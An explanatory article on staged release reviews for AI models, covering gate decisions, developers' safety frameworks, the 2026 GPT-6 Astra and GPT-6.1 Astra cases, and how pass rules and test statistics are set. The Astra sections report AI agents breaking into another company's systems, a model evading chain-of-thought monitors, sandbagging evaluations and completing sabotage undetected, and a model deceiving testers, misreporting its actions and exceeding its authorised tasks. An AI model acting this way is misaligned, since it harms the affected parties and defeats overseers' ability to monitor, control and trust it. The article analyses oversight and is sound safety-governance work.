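# Release decisions from safety evaluations in staged reviews

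## What a staged release review decides

A staged release review is a series of decision points, called gates, between building an AI system and releasing it to the public. At each gate, named people read the results of safety evaluations and decide whether the system may go on to the next stage, which may be use inside the company, access for a few outside partners, or a general launch. A safety evaluation tests what harmful things a system can do or tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold.

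The reviewers at a gate are often the developer's own senior staff. Under Amazon's framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, senior leaders read the safeguards results before a "go/no-go decision". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators, too, might eventually authorise the release of high-risk models, and might require more tests, safeguards or training if the evidence is insufficient.

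A gate can end in one of five decisions:

- Release. The system goes on to the next stage as it stands.
- Release with conditions. It goes on, but only to certain users, for certain uses, or under monitoring that the reviewers specify.
- Hold for more evidence. Nobody changes the system. Testers go and find out more about it.
- Return for changes. The developers alter the system or its safeguards and bring it back.
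- Stop. The organisation gives up the release, or withdraws a system that is already out.

Holding and returning both delay a launch, but they leave the reviewers with different evidence. After a hold, new results add to old ones that still describe the system, whereas after a return the old results may be out of date because the developers have changed the system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes release as a loop in which developers reassess the risk after each round of safeguards and, if it is still too high, add more safeguards, halt the release or recall the system.

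Real decisions do not always fit under one label. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the version "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

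Two months later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, moved the start of pre-training (the first long phase of training) for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay and that the company had raised the safety standard it must meet before training. Its chief executive could extend the delay if progress by January does not satisfy him, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). This looks like a return for changes with a date for the next review, made before the model exists. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in general release as well, so it is less clear what else the company held back.

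### From commercial promise to harm

Staged reviews come from product development. Robert Cooper, now an emeritus professor at McMaster University's business school, told an interviewer for Five is' *Stage-Gate* (2013) that he began by observing project teams in major firms. His term "stage-gate" appeared in print in 1988, and his *Stage-gate systems* (Cooper, 1990) presented the method as a new tool for managing new products. Cooper counts an earlier process from the 1960s, modelled on NASA's, as the first generation of such methods.

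In *The Stage-Gate Model*, an overview on his firm's website, Cooper divides a gate into deliverables, criteria and outputs. The project team brings results that everyone agreed on beforehand. Senior managers from several departments, called gatekeepers, then judge whether the project is ready for the next stage and worth the money. They can choose Go, Kill, Hold or Recycle, and a Go comes with a budget, a timeline and a date for the next gate. Cooper compares the process to five-card stud poker, in which the bets grow each round as players gain information. A criterion can be as simple as projected compound market growth of 6% or better, an example from KTN's *Stage-Gate*, a short guide for innovators.

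Cooper cites one survey in which 88% of US firms that develop new products used the method, and another that puts the worldwide share, including similar processes, at about 54%. He has a commercial interest in the method. The surveys also concern commercial products, so they are not evidence that gates catch dangerous systems.

Safety reviewers can keep Cooper's layout, but some of the reasoning behind it doesn't hold when a release can cause harm. A firm that backs a weak product loses its own money and may earn it back on the next one, but much of the loss from a dangerous system falls on people who had no say in its release. It is far from obvious that gains elsewhere can make up for that. Under the risk management principle "globally at least equivalent", an organisation may accept one risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. For advanced AI, though, Ziosi and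 colleagues find it unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

Missing evidence also calls for a different response in a safety review than in product development. Limited information is normal early in product development, and Cooper recommends keeping the first investments small. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a stricter gate for systems that look up documents before they answer. If evidence is missing, the outcome can be manual review or "not evaluable", but never a pass. A safety review needs a similar rule because a report can look equally clean whether a test found nothing or nobody ran it.

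The stake in Cooper's game is money, but in a release review it is mostly exposure, which means how many people can use the system, what the system can reach, and whether the developer can take it back. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the model, once other people have copied them.

### What the reviewers read

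Capability tests measure what harm a system could help with if someone tried to use it for that. They usually cover severe harms. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for instance, concentrates on catastrophic risks from chemical and biological agents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The results can be too low when testers fail to draw out everything the model can do.

Safeguard tests measure how well refusals, filters and other barriers withstand people who try to bypass them. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven developers. These attacks show that the barriers can be bypassed, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of unsuccessful attempts.

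Tests of a system's own conduct check for harm that no user asked for. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, might use access that nobody gave it to help it finish a task. OpenAI had this kind of worry about GPT-6.1 Astra, and a capability score or a filter test might not have exposed it.

Outside assessments are done by someone other than the developer and may cover capability, safeguards or conduct. The Next Web (2026) reports that, under an executive order of June 2026, developers in the United States can voluntarily offer certain models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Outside assessors need expertise, computing power and access to the model. Few organisations have all three, so Ziosi and colleagues question how independent and diverse such oversight can be.

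### A running example

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, someone makes a serious attempt to misuse a model during one year. The person has a 0.2 chance of gaining useful capability from the model. If they do, the safeguards have a 0.1 chance of failing. If the safeguards fail, monitoring has a 0.05 chance of failing to stop the harm.

| Step | Probability, given the steps before | Probability of getting this far | Out of 1,000 such attempts |
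|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt gains useful capability | 0.2 | 0.2 | 200 |
| Safeguards fail | 0.1 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Monitoring fails to stop the harm | 0.05 | 0.001 | 1 |

The end-to-end risk, the probability of harm after accounting for every stage and safeguard, is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. The figures for safeguards and monitoring are conditional probabilities, meaning that each is the chance of an event given that an earlier one has happened. So 0.05 is the rate at which monitoring misses attempts that have already beaten the safeguards. Monitoring's failure rate across all misuse could be quite different, and using that rate in the calculation could give a wrong answer.

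A threshold is the level of a measured capability, failure rate or risk at which the decision changes. It matters a good deal where in the chain an organisation puts it. A company that holds every model with a capability figure above 0.1 would hold this one. A company that looks only at end-to-end risk, and draws its line at 0.002, would release it on the same evidence. (Both limits are invented too.)

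Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. In the example, it is 0.001 if monitoring counts as a safeguard and 0.02 if it does not. If a report gives a residual risk without listing the safeguards it assumes, readers could misjudge the risk by a factor of twenty even if the figure is correct.

Developers can gather such figures into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the invented model, they would have to explain why 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 are believable, why they can be multiplied together, and why one in a thousand is tolerable for the planned release. Other industries have long used safety cases, but Ziosi and colleagues doubt how well the form suits advanced AI, because it was developed around mature technology and works less well where risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. The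 example has the same weakness, because it covers one route to harm and its result would leave out any route that nobody thought of.

Reviewers can make a false release, which lets out a system that should have been held, or a false hold, which keeps back a system that should have been released. Suppose the limit is again 0.002, and the safeguards really fail half the time although the tests put the rate at 0.1. The true risk is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.005, and reviewers who trust the tests make a false release. If 0.1 is instead the true rate and a poor test puts it at 0.3, the estimated risk rises to 0.003 and the reviewers make a false hold.

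Both errors are defined by the true risk and the limit, regardless of what happens afterwards. If the true risk is 0.001 and the limit is 0.002, release was correct under that rule even if the harm occurs. In practice, a false release is easier to notice because it may lead to a widely known incident, whereas people rarely get the chance to learn that a withheld model was safe.

### Why organisations review in stages

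Reviews are staged partly to limit cost. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing AI agents first by replaying known failures offline, which is the fastest kind of test to repeat. The agent is then tested in simulation, and after that in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can use tools and testers can attack it. The next step is shadow mode, in which the agent can read but its actions have no side effects. The developer then starts a small live rollout that can be quickly reversed, and keeps monitoring the agent. If an agent fails the offline replay, the developer can fix or drop it before paying for a sandbox or a live rollout.

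Reviewers can also learn things from later tests that they cannot learn from early ones. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) assigns hazard identification and component testing to early assessments, and safety checks under realistic conditions to later ones. The monitoring figure in the running example would be hard to estimate in a laboratory because it depends on staff, alerts and response times in actual service. Reviewers can gather that evidence during a limited release, while few people have access. Approval at the first gate then means that the model is fit for the next, restricted stage, not that anyone has accepted a 0.2 chance of harm.

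All this assumes that the early stages are fairly safe, but Scripps News reports that models breached other companies during testing in 2026. Developers also often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that outsiders know little about how companies make those decisions. If the first serious exposure happens inside the company, a review just before public launch comes too late to prevent it.

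### Gates that add information and gates that repeat it

The case for staging a review depends on reviewers having new evidence at each gate. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) describes such a design for AI tools that help security analysts. Gate 0 permits an offline trial once the architecture, the data boundary and the threat-model inputs exist. Gate 1 permits a shadow-mode pilot when read-only access, analyst training and monitoring are ready. Gate 2 permits controlled production and requires, among other things, the results of the pilot, which were not available at Gate 1.

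The company could review the invented model in two ways. It could test capability in March, safeguards in April and monitoring in May, and hold a gate after each test. The April reviewers would then know something that the March reviewers did not, and they might have good reason to decide differently. Or the company could finish all three tests in March and still hold three meetings, giving the reviewers one figure at each. By the last meeting the reviewers would have 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which they could have read on a single page on the first day, and the end-to-end risk would be 0.001 whether they received the figures together or separately.

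If the pass rule is the same and the reviewers apply it consistently, they should reach the same decision over three meetings as they would have from the single page. If the decisions differ, the cause must be the people, the rule or the presentation, which may include a psychological effect of splitting the review.

A gate that only presents known results again can still be useful, because a new reader may catch an arithmetic error or a lawyer may see a liability that the engineers overlooked. But three approvals based on the same test add no new test evidence, although three signatures on a file can easily give the impression that more testing was done.

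A waiting period gives decision-makers new evidence only if testing continues during it. According to Scripps News, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses newly trained models in research on future ones. If testers work through those two weeks, their results may change the decision made at the end.

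## How AI developers decide on releases now

Many AI developers set their own rules for release decisions in a frontier safety framework, a company policy for finding, measuring and limiting catastrophic risks from new models. Twelve companies published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, and the research group SaferAI compared them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. OpenAI's framework is useful to examine in detail because it names the office that makes the final decision, and because the company released one model and shelved the next version in September 2026.

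### From test results to a recommendation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers very large-scale harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks capabilities in three areas that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research).

The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the danger from an existing route to severe harm, for instance by helping a novice create a known biological threat. A model at Critical could open a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a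 goal.

OpenAI must test every frontier model it plans to offer outside the company, as well as any internal-only agent that is a big enough step up in capability. An old model can also need a new review if OpenAI releases its weights or lets customers train it further, because the earlier reports may then be out of date. If it is unclear whether a model needs a review, the decision goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of OpenAI.

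Testers begin with automated evaluations. For each one, OpenAI decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Testers use the best supporting software available and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, since a determined attacker would also try to get past refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because somebody may later find a better way to draw out its abilities. If the automated results leave doubt, the advisory group can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve outside experts or laboratory studies.

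The group receives the automated results in a Capabilities Report. It also considers other evidence, including how reliable the tests were, so a score above the preset level does not by itself establish that the model has reached a threshold. If the group finds that the model has reached one, it also needs a Safeguards Report. In that report, staff describe how the planned release could lead to severe harm, which safeguards address each route, how well those safeguards work, and how much risk remains. They consider harm from malicious users separately from harm that a misaligned model does on its own.

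In the running example, the 0.2 chance of gaining useful capability would go in the Capabilities Report. The 0.1 and the 0.05 would go in the Safeguards Report, where someone would have to multiply all three numbers. OpenAI requires that report to include an assessment of residual risk, but not a probability.

OpenAI used to check safeguards by rerunning capability tests on the protected model. It now calls that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately. A protected model might do badly on a capability test simply because it refused the questions, so a low score is little evidence of what someone who knows how to get past the refusals could do with the model. But assessing safeguards separately gives reviewers more work, because they must also judge how the safeguards perform together.

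| Step | Who acts | What they read | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Safety Advisory Group | Capabilities Report | Find the threshold crossed or not crossed, or ask for a deep dive |
| Safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | Both reports, the threat model, and the risk that other companies' models already pose | Recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend other conditions or stronger safeguards |
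| Decision | Chief executive or a delegate | The group's recommendation | Accept the residual risk and release, or refuse |
| Oversight | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | Reports the committee asks for | The committee can review the decision; the board can reverse it or order another course |

The group's options at the safeguards step roughly correspond to releasing, holding for more evidence, and returning for changes. It has no separate option to recommend stopping permanently. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

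### Who can object

The advisory group cannot block a release. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks, appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew. Leadership can also decide without involving the group.

Under the framework, only the board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but OpenAI does not need approval from the board or the committee before a launch. A reversal would achieve very little if the company had already published the model's weights.

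Employees can raise concerns about possible violations and request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. The group may also ask independent experts for an opinion, but it does not have to. The framework does not require the developer to delay a release until it has answered objections from employees or experts.

A clause on competitors gives OpenAI's leadership more discretion. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may change the safeguards it requires of its own models. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Even with those limits, the same test results could lead OpenAI to hold a model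 one month and release it the next because a competitor released a model without comparable safeguards in the meantime.

### What other developers commit to

OpenAI says its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Amazon's senior leaders read the safeguards results before deciding on a release. The published policies are less clear about what would make a company decide against a release.

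SaferAI's researchers scored each of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the process. For each score, they recorded the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere, which makes language models for businesses, had the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%.

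The gap between the median score and the best available practice is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median there is 20%, while a combination of the best existing commitments would score 75%. Companies could close much of that gap by adopting one another's commitments. For risk analysis, the same kind of combination would score only 39%, which suggests that some of the methods do not exist yet in any framework.

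The companies score poorly on independent checks. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive is zero. Anthropic scored 75% and is the only company that describes such a position in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, each scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. In other high-risk industries, people in these roles can resist commercial pressure to launch.

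The researchers also found that most developers keep their discretion over the most important decisions. Their frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing serious steps like pausing development, and often don't make clear who has the final say or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. If a framework requires only that risk be "acceptable", two executives could read the same report, reach opposite decisions, and both claim to have followed the policy.

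These scores are for documents, and a company might do more or less than it has written down. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring took subjective judgement. Their benchmark comes from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and colleagues, and Campos also worked on this study. Someone who thinks aviation and nuclear power are poor models for AI would probably choose different criteria. It would be harder to dismiss the missing risk tolerances, because without them an outsider cannot check whether a company has kept its word.

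### What the law requires

Two laws now attach consequences to these frameworks. The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, developers can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but it is not yet clear what would count as a violation. Developers that make vague commitments may therefore be harder to fine than those that make precise ones.

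On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets these rules (OpenAI, 2026). It covers smaller disasters than the older document, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not tracked categories in the older document.

Under this policy, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk is above an acceptable level unless it adds enough further safeguards. If it accepts the risk, it writes down its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. It records the results of its assessment in a model report and publishes details in a system card, the document that accompanies a launch. For its most capable models in the EU, it decides at least every six months whether the report needs an update.

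The requirement to write down what would undermine the decision could help a later reviewer know what to look for. But the policy, like the older one, leaves the hard part to judgement because it sets no overall figure for what is "acceptable".

### GPT-6 Astra: Critical, then released

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later. Astra, then in development, was not involved, but OpenAI still paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, along with other frontier training, while engineers improved isolation and monitoring.

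OpenAI then ran new internal evaluations of Astra in early August. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on the results and expert opinion, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Before the evidence was complete, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, required monitoring wherever the model acted as an agent, and said it would ask government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

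Whether this was what the framework required depends on how one reads it. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the text gives detailed security requirements only for High. Some work on Astra continued, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a slowdown rather than a halt. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet found the model to be Critical, and that the stricter controls it announced the same day were the missing specification. A critic could answer that a company should write such a standard before it needs it. Both readings fit the published text, a difficulty SaferAI's researchers describe.

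OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that, as of August 18, the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, was still on hold and a significant number of other workloads remained paused. Monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If staff received an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary and could not show within 30 minutes that it was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

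OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. In 2025 it had expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it on August 18. OpenAI restarted the large training run ten days later, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

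On September 1, OpenAI made its finding about Astra definite. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test with 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

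That is a fairly convincing capability case, partly because it does not depend on one benchmark. The case for the safeguards is harder to judge from outside. Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also built traps modelled on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol, running without the safeguards used in production, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

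These are large improvements, but they do not give the end-to-end risk. A refusal rate of 91.5% still lets through 8.5% of those attempts, and it does not show how many of them the later filters and monitors would stop. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but its announcement includes no combined estimate and no limit to compare one with. OpenAI published that conclusion two days before launch, while it was still running a new round of attacks on the safeguards.

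OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with conditions. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity work, such as writing an attack to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access for that kind of work, and planned to extend it later to more people who defend systems. It accepted that the safeguards would cause some false alarms. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that they might slow or stop legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

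However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Astra had more control over this reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

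OpenAI answered that these failures mostly appeared when testers had asked for them, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break restrictions overall. That may well be right, but it means one layer improved while another weakened, and the net effect depends on the size of each change. Suppose that in the running example better safeguards halve their failure rate to 0.05, while monitoring worsens, missing 0.1 of what reaches it instead of 0.05. The end-to-end risk is still 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001, although a report on the safeguards alone would make the model look twice as safe.

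On September 9, after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Later that month, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks tamper with software that the target relies on. This result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope, unless the two sets of tests measured different things. Mint does not report whether OpenAI had the institute's results before it decided.

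The public therefore knows a good deal about the evidence but much less about the decision. In its four posts between August 7 and September 3, OpenAI refers to itself as "we" and does not say who approved the release, a job the framework gives to the chief executive or a delegate. It also does not say what the advisory group recommended, whether any member disagreed, or whether the board committee looked at the case.

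OpenAI had at least one check before the one for public release. According to the system card, the company introduced alignment evaluations that could block a model from internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before most staff could use it as a coding agent. This earlier check may matter as much as the one before launch, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing.

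### GPT-6.1 Astra: an update that did not pass

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but news broke on September 28 that it had shelved the model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

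OpenAI's stated reasons concerned the model's behavior, whereas it had released Astra with a capability rating at the top of its scale. These decisions can be consistent. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a highly capable model can pass if its safeguards are good enough, and the company can argue that they are partly because the model reliably follows instructions. A version that ignores the limits of its task weakens that argument even if it is no more capable than the last one. However, it is unclear from the public reports whether OpenAI's reviewers reasoned this way, or whether they used the framework for this decision at all.

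The case is less well documented than it may appear. Rai, Mint and The Free Press Journal all rely on the same Wall Street Journal report, so their agreement adds little evidence. Their coverage doesn't include the names or scores of the two evaluations. It is also unclear whether OpenAI sent the release back for changes or stopped it, because the headlines differ on whether the company paused, shelved or scrapped it.

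Another incident makes the timing difficult to interpret. On September 20 an agent in training that was supposed to work offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. That is much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had described in August for the most serious alerts, though Mint does not give this alert's priority. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place.

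OpenAI said that the agent in this incident was not GPT-6.1 Astra. The incident could still have made the company's leaders less willing to release a model that tends to exceed its authority, or they may have held the model back because of the test results alone. Without a written account of the decision, an outsider cannot tell which explanation is right. OpenAI has also not given a score in these reports that GPT-6.1 Astra would need to reach before it could be reviewed again.

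## Setting the pass rule for one gate

A pass rule turns evaluation results into a gate decision, and reviewers write it before the results arrive. For each measure, they name the test, the conditions for running it and the threshold. They also decide how to combine the measures, how much testing is enough, and what happens if a result is missing. Without a rule written in advance, a company that wants to launch can see a 6% failure rate and then set the limit at 7%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists protection against such motivated reasoning among the arguments for setting limits on risk.

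Writing the rule early can also expose mistakes. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes a method for deciding whether a company should rely on an AI tool. The business owner, the model's owner and the risk staff agree on thresholds before anyone sees the results. In a pilot on three workflows at a global bank, agreeing on thresholds first revealed one pair that was the wrong way round and one design in which the model graded its own errors.

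### Combining several measures

Suppose reviewers assess three models on three measures. The first two measures come from the running example. They are the share of misuse attempts that get past the safeguards and the share of those that monitoring then misses. The third is the share of agent tasks in which the model takes an unauthorised action.

The reviewers could require a model to pass every measure. They could instead divide each result by its limit and release the model if the average is 1 or less, which would let strengths offset weaknesses. Or they could block any model that exceeds the limit on unauthorised actions and send any model that fails only other measures to human review.

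| Model | Safeguards fail (limit 5%) | Monitoring misses (limit 10%) | Unauthorised actions (limit 2%) | Every measure must pass | Strengths offset weaknesses | Some failures always block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4% | 3% | Hold | Release (0.77) | Block |
| B | 4.5% | 9% | 1.5% | Release | Release (0.85) | Release |
| C | 7% | 4% | 0.5% | Hold | Release (0.68) | Human review |

Requiring every measure to pass is easy to check, and it stops a developer from offsetting a dangerous result with a good one elsewhere. But it can hold the safer model. Under this rule, the reviewers would release model B and hold model C, even though C takes fewer unauthorised actions and has a lower risk from misuse. If 0.2 of attempts gain useful capability, as in the running example, that risk is 0.2 × 0.045 × 0.09, or about 0.0008, for B and 0.2 × 0.07 × 0.04, or about 0.0006, for C.

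Offsetting makes sense only between measures that guard against the same harm. The best case for it is that safeguards and monitoring are successive barriers on the same route to harm, so better monitoring can make up for weaker safeguards. This argument fails for model A, because good protection against malicious users does not stop a model from exceeding its authority on its own. When measures do guard against the same harm, it is better to calculate the risk than to average the scores.

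Averages also depend on the weights. In the bank pilot, Ali and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 at drafting credit memos. With equal weights, Llama 4 led by 2.59 to 2.45. When they gave more weight to accurate citations and to avoiding unsupported claims, Gemini 2.5 led by 2.62 to 2.37. They use the average only to rank systems, and require a system to pass every measure before the bank may rely on it. They expect fewer approvals to need reversing later as a result, but they haven't tested that.

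If some failures always block release and others go to human review, nobody has to argue about A, and a reviewer can do the calculation above for C. This takes staff time and leaves more to reviewers' discretion. If human review nearly always ends in release, the threshold has little effect.

Requiring a model to pass every measure also becomes harsher as measures are added. If an acceptable model has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests through bad luck, it will fail at least one about 40% of the time. Ali and colleagues would limit the problem by including only measures that correspond to a material harm.

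### What happens when a measure is missing

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, examined 38 test runs of a marketing assistant made up of several AI agents. The gate assessed product quality, not catastrophic risk. It checked whether the assistant completed tasks, kept track of the conversation, responded quickly enough, behaved safely, and cited sources when needed. A version passed if it met all five thresholds and failed if any result was below 70% of its threshold. Engineers reviewed anything in between.

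The gate passed 36 runs and rejected two. In both rejected runs, the assistant gave sources in only 50% of the cases that required them, below the 80% threshold. When Maiorano recalculated the decisions without that measure, all 38 runs passed. Removing the safety measure instead did not change any decisions.

This is weaker evidence than it may sound, because the two runs count as severe failures only on the measure that Maiorano removed. They met every other threshold, so they were bound to pass without it. There is no independent evidence of how much harm those versions would have done.

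The same data show how an average can hide a bad result. Under the averaging rule in the table above (with the threshold divided by the result where higher is better), the first rejected version would have scored 0.97 and passed. The second would have scored 1.02 and failed, but only because it was slower, so response time would have decided whether an assistant that left out half its required sources could go ahead.

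The 70% line may also be too lenient for safety. The safety threshold was 95%, so a version failed outright only if it passed fewer than 70% of that, or 66.5% of the safety tests. A version that failed 30% of the tests would have gone to the engineers for a closer look. That might be tolerable for a marketing tool in internal testing, but a safety review should set the line for each measure according to the harm a failure could cause.

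### Allowing for luck in the tests

A test covers only a sample of what a system might do, so the result is partly luck. Suppose testers run 300 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. If the true rate were higher than this bound, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%.

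Now suppose they see two failures in 100 trials. The observed rate is 2%, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 6.2%, the true failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing two or fewer failures. If the limit is 5%, the result passes on the observed rate but fails on the upper bound. The pass rule must therefore specify which figure to compare with the limit, or two honest reviewers could reach opposite decisions from the same test.

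If reviewers use the observed failure rate, developers can benefit from testing less, because a system that fails 10% of the time still has a 35% chance of getting through ten trials without a failure. Using the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate instead requires developers to run enough trials to bring that bound down to the limit. For a 5% limit, that means 59 trials with no failures, or 124 with two.

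Using the upper bound also causes more false holds. A system with a true failure rate of 4% is within the 5% limit, but in a test of 100 trials its upper bound would exceed the limit about nine times in ten. Running more trials reduces the problem, but the number needed soon becomes impractical for rare failures. Testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show directly that a rate is below one in a thousand.

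These figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Safety tests often meet neither condition. If 300 prompts consist of ten attacks, each reworded 30 times, they may provide little more information than ten trials, and the upper bound after ten clean trials is 26%. Ali and colleagues face a similar problem with passages from the same document, and recommend calculating the uncertainty over whole documents.

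*AGO AI Quality Gate* points out that test sets often contain a larger share of critical cases than ordinary traffic does, so the overall pass rate doesn't reflect ordinary traffic unless someone reweights the cases. Attackers choose their prompts deliberately. Someone with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a skilled attacker would also learn from the failures.

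A confidence bound does not cover grading errors either. In the AGO paper, AI models judged whether answers stuck to their source documents, and researchers compared the verdicts with reference labels. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the cheaper model, gpt-4.1-nano, scored 0.603. All its verdicts were well formed, so reviewers would have seen no sign of the errors in the output. The stronger model, gpt-4o, scored 0.783 overall but only 0.62 on legal contracts. More test cases would make the result more precise but would not correct the judge's mistakes.

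### Two designs: AGO and EnterpriseVal

AGO, the gate for systems that look up documents before answering, and EnterpriseVal, the method from the bank pilot, are also product-quality gates. Neither paper offers evidence about catastrophic risk, but both address problems that safety reviewers also face.

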